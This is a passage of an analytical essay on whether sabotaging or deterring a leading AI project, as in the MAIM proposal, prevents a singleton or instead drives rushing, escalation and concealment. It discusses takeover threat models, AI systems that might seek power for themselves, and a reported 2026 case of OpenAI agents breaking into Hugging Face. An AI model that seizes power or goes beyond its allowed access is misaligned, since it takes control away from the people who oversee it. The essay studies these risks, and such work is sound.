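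Research on sabotage in contests supports the idea that a leader should expect to be a target. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of this research, concludes that competitors direct most sabotage at the ablest player. In judo, for example, athletes commit more fouls against higher-ranked opponents. In *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004), students competed in groups of three over 30 rounds. In each round, players could first pay to make effort more expensive for the others. When only one player had an advantage, that favourite received 74% of the maximum possible sabotage, against 58% for the underdogs. When two of the three were favourites, they received hardly more than the underdog. A project that is clearly ahead therefore has more reason to worry about sabotage than one of several near the front.

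Evidence on how people respond is mixed. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) paid students to address and fill envelopes for half an hour. A $25 bonus for the best of eight workers raised output by about one envelope per person when only the experimenter judged the work. In another version, the workers also counted and rated one another's envelopes, so they could improve their chances of winning by marking down competitors. Output then fell by about two and a half envelopes per person, to below the level with no bonus. Only 60% of these workers expected an honest count, and Carpenter and colleagues attribute the fall in effort to that distrust.

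Quality also fell, according to a postal worker who checked the envelopes. A project that responded this way would become both slower and more careless, so its opponents would gain time but not the extra safety they might expect from the delay.

Engel and Simon (2025) got the opposite result for speed in *Sabotaging competitors, both real and illusory*. They asked 560 people, most of them students, to count ones and zeros in a series of tables. In one version, the faster member of each pair won a bonus. Some participants could pay to add time to their competitor's recorded result. People competing for the bonus finished in 128 seconds on average when this sabotage was possible and 142 seconds when it was not. Across all versions, people finished about nine seconds faster when sabotage was possible.

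Engel and Simon suggest that the difference comes from what participants knew. In the earlier experiments, participants learned how they were doing before they could sabotage anyone, so those in front could relax and those behind could get discouraged. In the newer experiment, participants chose whether to sabotage others before they started, without knowing who was ahead. AI companies are somewhere in between, since they can test a rival's released models but not its unreleased ones.

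A few people in the experiment by Harbring and colleagues worked harder the more sabotage they suffered. Some underdogs even spent more on effort than they could gain by winning. Most players, however, cut back as effort became more expensive. A threatened AI project's response might depend on the temperament of a few managers, who may not react as the average player did.

None of these experiments tests Hoffman's warning fully. Participants could not escape further sabotage by finishing early, and their mistakes could not cause a disaster for everyone. In Engel and Simon's experiment, anyone who miscounted a table had to do another one, so there was little to gain from carelessness. The result is evidence that a threat can make people hurry, but not that they will take dangerous shortcuts.

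The stakes also matter. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, another laboratory study, found that people work harder and sabotage more when the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay is larger. The gap between controlling the world and not controlling it is about as large as possible, which suggests both more attacks on a leading AI project and more effort to finish it. But nobody knows whether a pattern found with small sums extends that far.

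According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, sabotage stops making sense once the leader is too far ahead to catch, which gives a leader a reason to build that lead quickly. But a player can also avoid attack by not appearing to lead, and in theory, players in a long contest may hold back early so that others don't sabotage them later. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013), in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, find that concealing the standings partway through a contest restores the incentive to work hard early. A threatened AI project could also hide its progress. It then wouldn't have to choose between rushing and giving up, but outsiders would know less about it.

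### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project shows how fear of an enemy can speed up dangerous work. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) recounts how the physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to act, because Szilárd feared that Germany would get the bomb first and use it to conquer other countries. If Germany was racing for a bomb, finishing first looked like the only protection.

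But Germany was not racing. In June 1942 it decided against a crash programme, partly because its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Belfield thinks the American effort brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German programme to deter and resigned, the only scientist on the project to do so. A project that starts to rush because of a threat may therefore keep rushing after the threat has gone.

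Belfield's other example is the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, which rested on the false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear strategist at RAND, feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American bombers before they could retaliate. His fear more closely resembles the fear of sabotage, because he expected an attack on the forces that protected his country. He worked seventy-hour weeks, and he didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. Belfield estimates that the false alarm brought the build-up forward by about five years, and the United States did not slow down when it learned the truth.

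Secrecy helped both mistakes persist. Officials threatened Rotblat with deportation if he told colleagues why he was leaving, and the US government classified the corrected missile estimate above Top Secret. A threatened AI project that restricts information to protect itself could make the same mistake, because fewer people would be able to notice that the danger had passed.

Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he judged people with hindsight. They also objected that he only briefly mentioned cases in which governments had underestimated a rival, and left them out of his conclusions. For example, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to take about ten years to build a bomb, but it took four. Belfield agreed that the scientists' original decision was arguably right given what they knew, and said he had meant the essay as a cautionary tale rather than a general pattern. His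 cases show that fear can cause an unnecessary rush, but not how often this happens.

The wartime atomic bomb projects provide little evidence about how a project responds to sabotage. The Americans hurried because they feared an enemy's weapon, and nobody had seriously damaged their project. The Allies did sabotage Germany's supply of heavy water in 1943 and 1944, but Germany did not respond with a crash programme. It was short of materials and workers, and its leaders did not expect a bomb in time to save them, so they had little reason to rush even if another attack was likely.

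### What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

AI companies have changed several of their safety commitments since 2025, and some companies have cited competition as a reason. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) describes the clause as "letting it lower the bar if a rival ships first".

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the earlier policy, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. Kaplan told Time that it made little sense to make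 commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, disagreed about whether the company had ever promised to pause alone. The new policy also introduced regular risk reports and a public plan for safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

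Other companies besides Anthropic also retreated. In July 2026, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

These changes support the belief that companies can trade safety for speed, since the companies treat a pause as a competitive disadvantage. But competitive pressure is only indirect evidence about the effect of sabotage. A company that loses a race still has its staff, its computers and most of its customers. Sabotage could deprive it of all of these, so the fear of sabotage might have a stronger effect. On the other hand, a company can protect itself against sabotage in ways that don't help against a faster rival. Also, a company that weakens a written promise doesn't necessarily do less safety work.

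Later in 2026 the same two companies slowed down in some respects even though competition had not eased. OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that pauses releases can still train new models, so a release pause is weaker evidence of restraint than a pause in development. Still, companies that fear their own systems do not always hurry under pressure.

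Governments may be more inclined to rush. Axios quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. Officials who see a competitor this way would probably be even more alarmed by a sabotage campaign. They would also have more power than a company's managers to order scientists to skip a test.

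### Slowing down to improve security

A project that expects another attack might also spend time defending itself. It could limit who can copy its model weights, check its staff more thoroughly, or move its training to a guarded site, all of which would slow research. Defence can also be expensive. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2005 report that American firms were spending between 8% and 24% of their computing budgets on data security.

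Iraq responded to Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor by dispersing and hiding its nuclear plants. Its programme became larger and harder to find, but Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

The invented model shows when security would be worth the delay. Suppose that *h* is 1, the system is ready for safety work, and three months of security work would cut *h* to 0.2. Opponents might stop the project during those three months, but if it survives, the managers can reasonably spend the full 1.79 years on safety.

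| What the managers do | Opponents stop the project | Safe launch | Unsafe launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Improve security first | 46% | 45% | 9% |

Improving security first is better for the managers and much safer for everyone else. Opponents who want to prevent any singleton do slightly worse, because the chance that the project launches something rises from 50% to 54%.

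The managers would choose security if it took up to about ten months. If they had two years of development left, they would accept almost two and a half years of security work, because that work would also protect the development. A project is therefore more likely to build strong defenses after an early attack and to rush after a late one. A suppressor who attacks early and fails may find the next attack much harder.

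Better security could also make safety work less effective, for instance if the project stopped admitting outside evaluators. In the model, this would raise τ. But with *h* at 0.2, τ would have to rise from one year to five before a launch was as likely to be unsafe as a rushed one.

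## Whether the threat of sabotage restrains the leader

The managers of a threatened project may rush, or they may stop to improve security. They or their government might also decide that superintelligence isn't worth pursuing if somebody will sabotage the project before it is finished. If the threat deters them in this way, nobody needs to carry it out, so there is no attack that could put a worse project in the lead.

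*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known plan of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper deals with rivalry between states, above all the United States and China. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

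### How MAIM would work

Suppose a government learns that a rival is close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it may soon be able to disarm everyone else. If it loses control, the AI may endanger everyone, including the rival's allies. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that either outcome threatens the government's survival, and that it will disable the rival's project rather than wait. A promise of good behaviour wouldn't change this. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the plan's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that Russia wouldn't be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

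The possible attacks form an escalation ladder that runs from covert operations that spoil a training run, through physical damage to data centres, to wider hostilities. A government that starts at the bottom gives its rival a chance to back down at each step and learns whether a mild attack is enough.

If every leading state expects to be sabotaged, none should dare to bid for dominance. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower attacks because the other could still destroy it. But MAIM relies on striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison looked more encouraging in September 2025, before the second war with Iran, than it does now. Years of threats did not keep Iran from building up its enrichment plants, though they may be one reason it stopped short of building a weapon.

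Hendrycks and Khoja list several measures to make the standoff less dangerous. Governments would discuss which kinds of AI work they find intolerable and how they would respond to it. They would accept inspections and other forms of verification. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival would see the defences as a drastic escalation.

That last measure conflicts with a threatened project's interest in better security, so a government that wanted MAIM to last would have to stop its own companies from improving their security. It also conflicts with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because a data centre that a foreign government can easily get into may also be easy for others to steal from.

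MAIM is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states could rely on verification instead.

### Which step would trigger an attack

Deterrence works only if the target has some idea of what it must not do. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps. China would have to choose which step to risk a war over, and each would look only slightly worse than the one before.

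Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM already has a line. They draw it at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems do entirely by themselves. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation without human help.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. A government that waited for a recursion would be reacting at the last possible moment, and some researchers think the process could be over before anyone abroad had identified it. But an earlier line is hard to draw because skill at AI research comes with general progress. A model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, and its abilities may keep growing after training as people find new ways to use it. Even the developers can't reliably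 predict these gains, so a foreign government has little chance of doing so.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. If that proves too optimistic, they say, the inspections that MAIM recommends could support drawing the line earlier.

Experience since then supports the critics. METR found that AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic, but no particular increase in pace is clearly the point at which China should object.

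Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney's later review of the arguments on both sides, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get a jet shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

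These examples show that vague threats can work when both sides would recognise the forbidden act. A national power cut or a jet in foreign airspace is hard to miss, but a gradual speed-up in research is easier to overlook, and most of it takes place inside a company.

Abecassis also finds the plan circular. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage gives a government the leverage to demand inspections. But a threat against an activity the government can't see is weak until the inspections are in place. The government could threaten something else its rival values, including targets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis expects states to resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to begin with ordinary espionage and add inspections later, so their answer depends on spies seeing more than Jason Ross Arnold thought they could.

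### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis separates two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its attempt will fail, as when a country arms an ally that expects an invasion. Deterrence by punishment persuades a rival that even success would leave it worse off, as the threat of economic sanctions can. The lower steps of the MAIM ladder are forms of denial. Strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment, but it may not deter anyone unless it makes failure nearly certain.

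He doubts that sabotage can do that. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to a saved copy if somebody corrupts it. Malware that destroys hardware would have to reach machines of different designs under different operators, who could switch them off once they noticed. Even Stuxnet left most of the centrifuges it could have reached undamaged. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly thinks that neither the United States nor China could openly attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

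Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects much more fragile. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chain for advanced chips is so delicate that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A project could protect itself, but doing so would slow it down.

The point about chips is the most convincing, because a project that has lost its hardware can't restore it from a saved copy. The point about size has weakened since Anthropic disclosed how little computing power most of its 2026 models needed. But recursive self-improvement would still require a lot of hardware, since thousands of AIs doing research would need computers to run on and to test their ideas.

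Cyberattacks became easier in 2026, the year OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but AI can also help defenders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a large project might use so many AIs to fix its security flaws that even a determined state could not break in. They add that states with strong cyber forces have seldom managed to do severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, even in wartime.

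Abecassis has some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies. In two of these, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both without stopping either. He had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and the outcome of such an exercise depends heavily on how much damage its organisers think sabotage does.

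If that pattern is realistic, sabotage would keep slowing both sides. Suppose each side's attacks set the other back four months a year, so that both advance at two-thirds of their normal pace. A follower that was six months behind would now need nine months to reach the leader's present level. The leader's advantage in capability would be the same, but the leader would have three more months to test its systems before the follower reached that level. If only the leader is attacked, the follower catches up in a year and a half. Mutual sabotage could therefore give the leader more time for safety work, whereas one-sided sabotage takes that time away.

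Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious. They think deterrence could slow both sides for a while, which would give researchers time to work on safety. But it can't stop people from finding better algorithms or designing better chips, so frontier progress would eventually stop depending on the big data centres that are easiest to attack. They also think governments in a standoff would want AI systems that can outmanoeuvre a powerful enemy, and training for that purpose might produce systems that seek power for themselves. They are unsure how much the standoff would add to this risk, since governments would want AI that favours their own side anyway.

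### What the leader stands to lose

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a different objection to MAIM in 2025. They argued that a country loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having a rival wreck it, so it may as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage.

A simple calculation shows when this objection holds. Let *W* be the value to the leading country of getting superintelligence first, *H* the value of holding back, and *M* the value of having its project sabotaged. If *p* is the probability that sabotage succeeds, carrying on is worth (1 − *p*)*W* + *pM*. Holding back is better if

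*p* > (*W* − *H*)/(*W* − *M*).

The values below are invented, on a scale where a catastrophe is 0 and a safe victory is 100.

| Situation | *W* | *H* | *M* | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage costs no more than stopping | 100 | 40 | 40 | Certainty |
| Sabotage brings further losses | 100 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| A sabotaged project still wins half the time | 100 | 40 | 60 | No chance is high enough |
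| Sabotage brings further losses, and half of all victories end in catastrophe | 50 | 40 | 20 | 33% |

In the first row, anything less than certain sabotage fails to deter, as Rehman and his colleagues argue. The second row adds some punishment, such as attacks on other industries, and deterrence becomes possible. The third row matches the tabletop exercises, where sabotage only delays a project and a country that carries on does better than one that stops. Abecassis also thinks delay is too weak a threat when world domination is at stake, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

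The last row suggests that deterrence depends heavily on the leader's fear of the technology. The threat of sabotage has to be 75% certain to deter a confident leader, but only 33% certain to deter one that thinks its own AI is as likely to destroy it as to serve it.

The value of holding back, *H*, also depends on what the rival would do. If the rival would take the lead, *H* might fall from 40 to 20, and even in the second row only the certainty of sabotage would deter the leader. A saboteur that wants the leader to stop therefore has to offer to stop too. Delaney thinks China might do this, because a government frightened enough of superintelligence to attack an American project would probably accept limits on its own project.

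Governments don't always choose the option with the higher average value. Abecassis notes that states often avoid risks, and a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them from carrying on even if doing so is better on average. But fear of a rival or pressure at home could make leaders take the risk instead.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a country that refuses to stop. Such a country would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it ignored repeated warnings, others would learn how aggressive its intentions were. A threat aimed specifically at recursion might also lead it to use less dangerous methods. This would be deliberate displacement, meant to move the project from the fastest and most dangerous route to a slower one. It works only if outsiders can tell which route the project has taken.

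### The risk of escalation

A government that threatens sabotage has to consider how its target would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be an even greater provocation. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and if American leaders expect this, the threat no longer restrains them.

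Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any attack, fortifying its data centres and hiding how far its AI has advanced. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines and escalation. This strategy would produce a hidden and heavily defended project, the outcome Hendrycks and Khoja most want to avoid.

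Better security could also make the standoff more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what would happen if AI projects became so secure that cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked. A frightened government would have no option milder than a missile strike, and might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced system there. MAIM is therefore most stable while covert sabotage still works. Delaney accepts this and suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want them to have the highest level of cybersecurity.

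Mazarr quotes a 2025 critique he wrote with two colleagues, in which they predict that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Because nobody could be sure when the critical moment had come, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then prevent the attack. Each side would therefore have a reason to finish first, so the rush effect would apply to whole countries.

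Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence, which they think would lead rational states to escalate even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They see MAIM as adding rules to a conflict that is coming anyway. They also reject the charge by Rehman and his colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", because they see the threat as self-defence against a coercive bid for total dominance.

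Whether this reply succeeds depends on what governments would do if left to themselves. If they are already preparing to attack each other's AI projects, talks and a ladder of milder steps should make war less likely. But if they see AI as an ordinary industry, persuading them that a rival's data centre threatens their survival could create the danger that MAIM is supposed to manage. The newsletter Import AI calls this a trap for people in AI policy, who must decide how much to tell leaders about what powerful AI might do.

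Covert sabotage, supposedly the mild option, can also hide the facts that would make a government back down. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already got into its systems. Both sides might then expect to win.

### Would a government attack at all?

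RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the political factors that push states towards preventive war and apply them to three scenarios involving AGI. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop somebody else from getting one. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

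The second finding is awkward for MAIM, which relies on trailing states to threaten the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the country to fear is one that already has AGI and wants to stop others from catching up. It may also be better placed to attack, since its AI could help. A credible threat of sabotage would then restrain the followers and protect the leader's position, which would make a singleton more likely.

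In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that a government would attack to stop superintelligence. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, so officials may dismiss the idea as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so bombing the rival's data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

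But Rendall and colleagues don't rule it out. In 1962 the United States accepted a real chance of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do the same to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. By then it might be too late to stop it, if Abecassis is right about how fast recursive self-improvement could go. A threat that leaders would carry out only at the last moment gives a project little reason to slow down before then.

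Much depends on what leaders believe about advanced AI. Import AI says the race to build it makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". A RAND summary reprinted in UNDEF's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that leaders who don't know what AGI can do may fear the worst and act early, or may hesitate to take a great risk against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

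Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to understand the stakes. They argue that intelligence services need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI work, and that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on its data centres. This is a good reason to expect espionage and perhaps covert sabotage. It is a weaker reason to expect missile strikes, which a head of government would have to approve.

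Mazarr sees little sign so far that either government thinks in these terms. American officials believe that they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so that neither side faces a single moment when it must attack or submit. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make themselves more resilient. If he is right about the pace, both the motive behind MAIM and the case for expecting a singleton are weak.

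Delaney is one of the few writers to estimate the probability of each step in the argument. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that Chinese sabotage makes the United States back down.

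| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States carries on | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

These three probabilities are one researcher's judgments. The chance that the United States backs down would be 39% if each were ten percentage points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower.

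The third row is where suppression is most likely to backfire. The United States would have lost at least six months, would expect further attacks and would still be trying to finish. By Delaney's numbers, this outcome has a 40% chance if China attacks effectively. He doesn't estimate how often it would lead to war or to careless work.

Delaney also points out that the threat might work before anyone attacks. If American leaders thought that China would strike and that they would have to give way, their best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. China would struggle to tell whether the threat had ended the race or only hidden it.

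### Games in which both sides sabotage

Game theory can show whether two states would settle into restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, which they play only once, cooperation gives the highest economic growth. But each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon.

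In Root's first game, the threat of sabotage restrains neither country. Both carry it out, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This is closer to the tabletop exercises than to MAIM, where the expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter dangerous projects.

Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. According to RAND's summary, each addition makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating later, as it could in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

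The last version adds dangers to both countries that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of AI to others, and AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. These dangers could create the conditions for cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI. As in the last row of the table on sabotage, states have more reason to hold back when they fear the technology as well as each other.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the contest is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it risks war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. Both states therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning a race, but each will race if it expects the other to.

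Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example in which two countries get 5 points each if both hold back. If one races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. They stress that only the order of these numbers matters, but the numbers can illustrate how much trust restraint requires. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 5*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so it should hold back if *q* is above one third.

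In a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, because racing is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to hold back. A threat of sabotage can make racing alone less attractive, which can turn the dilemma into a game where enough trust prevents a race. But each act of sabotage may also convince the victim that its rival wants to win rather than to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hope that deterrence would allow time for cooperation, but warn that the hostility it causes could undermine most of that cooperation. With their numbers, a threat that lowered trust (*q*) from 50% to 30% would start the race it was meant to prevent, unless it also made racing less rewarding.

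## When suppression prevents a singleton

Even if threats don't restrain the leading project, an attack may give its rivals time to catch up. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman says one possible effect of suppression is that other projects overcome some of the leader's lead and no singleton forms. This can happen even if rivals don't catch up completely, because a project whose lead falls from ten months to two may still have the best AI in the world without being able to dominate everyone else.

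One successful attack doesn't settle the matter, because the next leader may succeed where the last one failed.

### What the suppressors need

Hoffman expects coordinated suppression to work only if there are several other capable projects and they detect the leader early enough to act. If the leader has just one serious rival, stopping the leader puts that rival in front with nobody to restrain it. With four or five capable projects, the rest can combine against whichever gets ahead.

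After stopping one project from forming a singleton, the others have to keep stopping any that come close later. Suppose that 20 projects come close, one after another, and that the others have a 95% chance of stopping each one. Their chance of stopping all 20 is only 36%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, they would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Permanent suppression is therefore much more plausible if something else makes attempts rare, such as computer security good enough to rule out some ways of seizing power.

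The coalition's members may also have different reasons for wanting to stop today's leader. Hoffman writes that some may wish to preserve a world of several powers, while others hope to form a singleton themselves later.

An invented example shows how this could split them. Two projects, one strong and one weak, trail the leader. Each scores controlling a singleton at 100, a lasting balance of power at 40, and living under someone else's singleton at 0. If they leave the leader alone, there is an 80% chance that it dominates them and a 20% chance of a balance, so each expects a score of 8. If they suppress it, the strong project has a 50% chance of winning later, the weak one has a 10% chance, and the chance of a balance is still 20%. The strong project then expects 58 and the weak one 18.

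Both the weak and the strong project gain from suppression, but the leader could break up their coalition by offering the weak project a share of its future resources worth 25. An agreement that nobody will ever form a singleton would be worth 40 to each member, enough to keep the weak project loyal. But the strong project, the coalition's most useful member, has the most reason to reject such an agreement because it would rather keep its 58.

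The leader's offer works only if the weak project believes it. Hoffman imagines AIs that rewrite their own goals to guarantee such a bargain. A government can't do that, and its promise would mean little once nobody could punish it for breaking its word.

Followers can also close the gap without attacking anyone. Hoffman suggests that they might share their algorithms to advance faster than projects outside the group. Theft can also help them catch up. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for a country that tries to win the race: if its rivals can steal its research, they keep pace, and if they can't, they may attack. Sharing and theft give a leader less reason to fear destruction than sabotage does, but they speed up the followers, and the close race that results can put pressure on safety.

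### When the suppressor becomes the singleton

A body that could stop every future leading AI project, against any resistance, would itself be close to a singleton. It might still not meet Bostrom's definition, because a body that polices only AI doesn't set taxes or draw borders. But if advanced AI becomes the main source of power, whoever decides who may have it could probably take over those functions too.

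Owen Cotton-Barratt would count a world of closely cooperating agents as a "cooperative singleton". Hoffman replied with a borderline case between one power and several. In his example, most of the powerful AIs agree to share power and together design an oversight system that can take over any of them at will. This system has a singleton's power but does nothing except enforce the agreement. If nobody can ever change its instructions, a mistake in the agreement is permanent.

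Hoffman also describes a more decentralised arrangement with nobody in charge, in which a few large firms rent out many weaker AI assistants. Any one firm could become more efficient by turning all its resources over to a single powerful AI, but the other firms' assistants watch for this and would jointly block it. The monitoring makes everyone less efficient, and the arrangement lasts only while no firm can overpower all the others.

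Real institutions could fall at different points between these examples. A treaty with inspections is the furthest from a singleton. Inspectors report violations, but each government decides how to respond. A powerful member can expel the inspectors or leave, much as Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 strikes. Because members have that freedom, the treaty doesn't rule them, but it also can't guarantee that no singleton will ever form.

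Which AI projects an alliance can stop depends largely on how its members vote. If each member can block action, the alliance can't stop a member's own project, just as the UN Security Council can't act against a permanent member that uses its veto. Such an alliance might prevent an outsider from forming a singleton while protecting a member that is trying to form one. If a majority can overrule any member and has the force to carry out its decisions, the alliance is much closer to being a singleton itself, though it could still break up because its members keep their own armies and interests.

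A single state that enforced a worldwide ban would itself be close to a singleton. It would have to defeat any government that resisted, including nuclear powers, and a state able to do that already has a decisive strategic advantage. If it used advanced AI to enforce the ban, it would also be the leading AI project. Someone who fears all singletons equally would therefore gain nothing from the ban, though someone who fears only an uncontrolled AI, or a particular government, might still accept it.

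The problem is less severe if suppression is temporary. A coalition might keep power divided for 20 years while its members build defences that make a takeover impossible, and then disband. It would need a great deal of power during those years, but would not have to keep that power afterwards.

### One power or several

This effort makes sense only if a world with several powerful AI projects is safer than one with a singleton. In one of the strongest recent arguments that it is, Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controls a superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign armies also has a decisive advantage at home. If a company, a project leader or part of the security services had that control, it could stage a coup far more easily. An American victory in the race could therefore end the democracy it was supposed to protect. Having several powers would not prevent a coup inside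 each of them, but no single ruler would control everyone.

The number of projects may matter less for technical safety. In a comment on Hoffman's essay, Jessica Taylor argued that a method for making several superintelligences cooperate with humans could also make a single one act on humans' behalf. Hoffman thought this plausible but far from certain. He compared AIs to corporations, which do much more harm when they collude or hold a monopoly.

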